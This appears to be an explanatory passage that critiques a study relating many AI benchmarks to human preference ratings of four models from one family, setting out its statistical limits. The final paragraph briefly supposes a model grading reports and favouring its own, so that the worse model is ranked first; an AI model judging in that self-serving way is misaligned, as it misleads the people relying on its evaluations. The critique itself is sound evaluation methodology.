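Most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences, and tests of knowledge and common sense were among the best predictors. However, most benchmarks had no correlation with preferences on help with language and open questions, and the correlation was negative on safety and resistance to manipulation. A developer who relied on benchmarks could therefore have missed that people found the more capable models worse on safety.

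But four models from one family are a very narrow basis for the positive result. They differ mainly in size, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so if all 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about six or seven would still match the human ranking perfectly. The researchers also used about 150 benchmark scores to predict each model's human scores from the other three models. The predictions were mostly close, but the researchers warn against reading too much into them with so few models.

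The study also reports that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations between benchmarks and human evaluations. No set of benchmarks could have produced a fourth, because the study covered only four models, and four scores can vary in only three independent ways once their average is subtracted.

Models from different companies would be a harder test of the idea, because they differ in more than size. Suppose two companies' models score the same on an index of benchmark results, but when an engineering firm's staff grade the reports each model writes, one averages 80 per cent and the other 60. The index would not have helped the firm choose between them. Having the models grade the reports would save staff time, but a model that favours its own reports could rank the worse model first.
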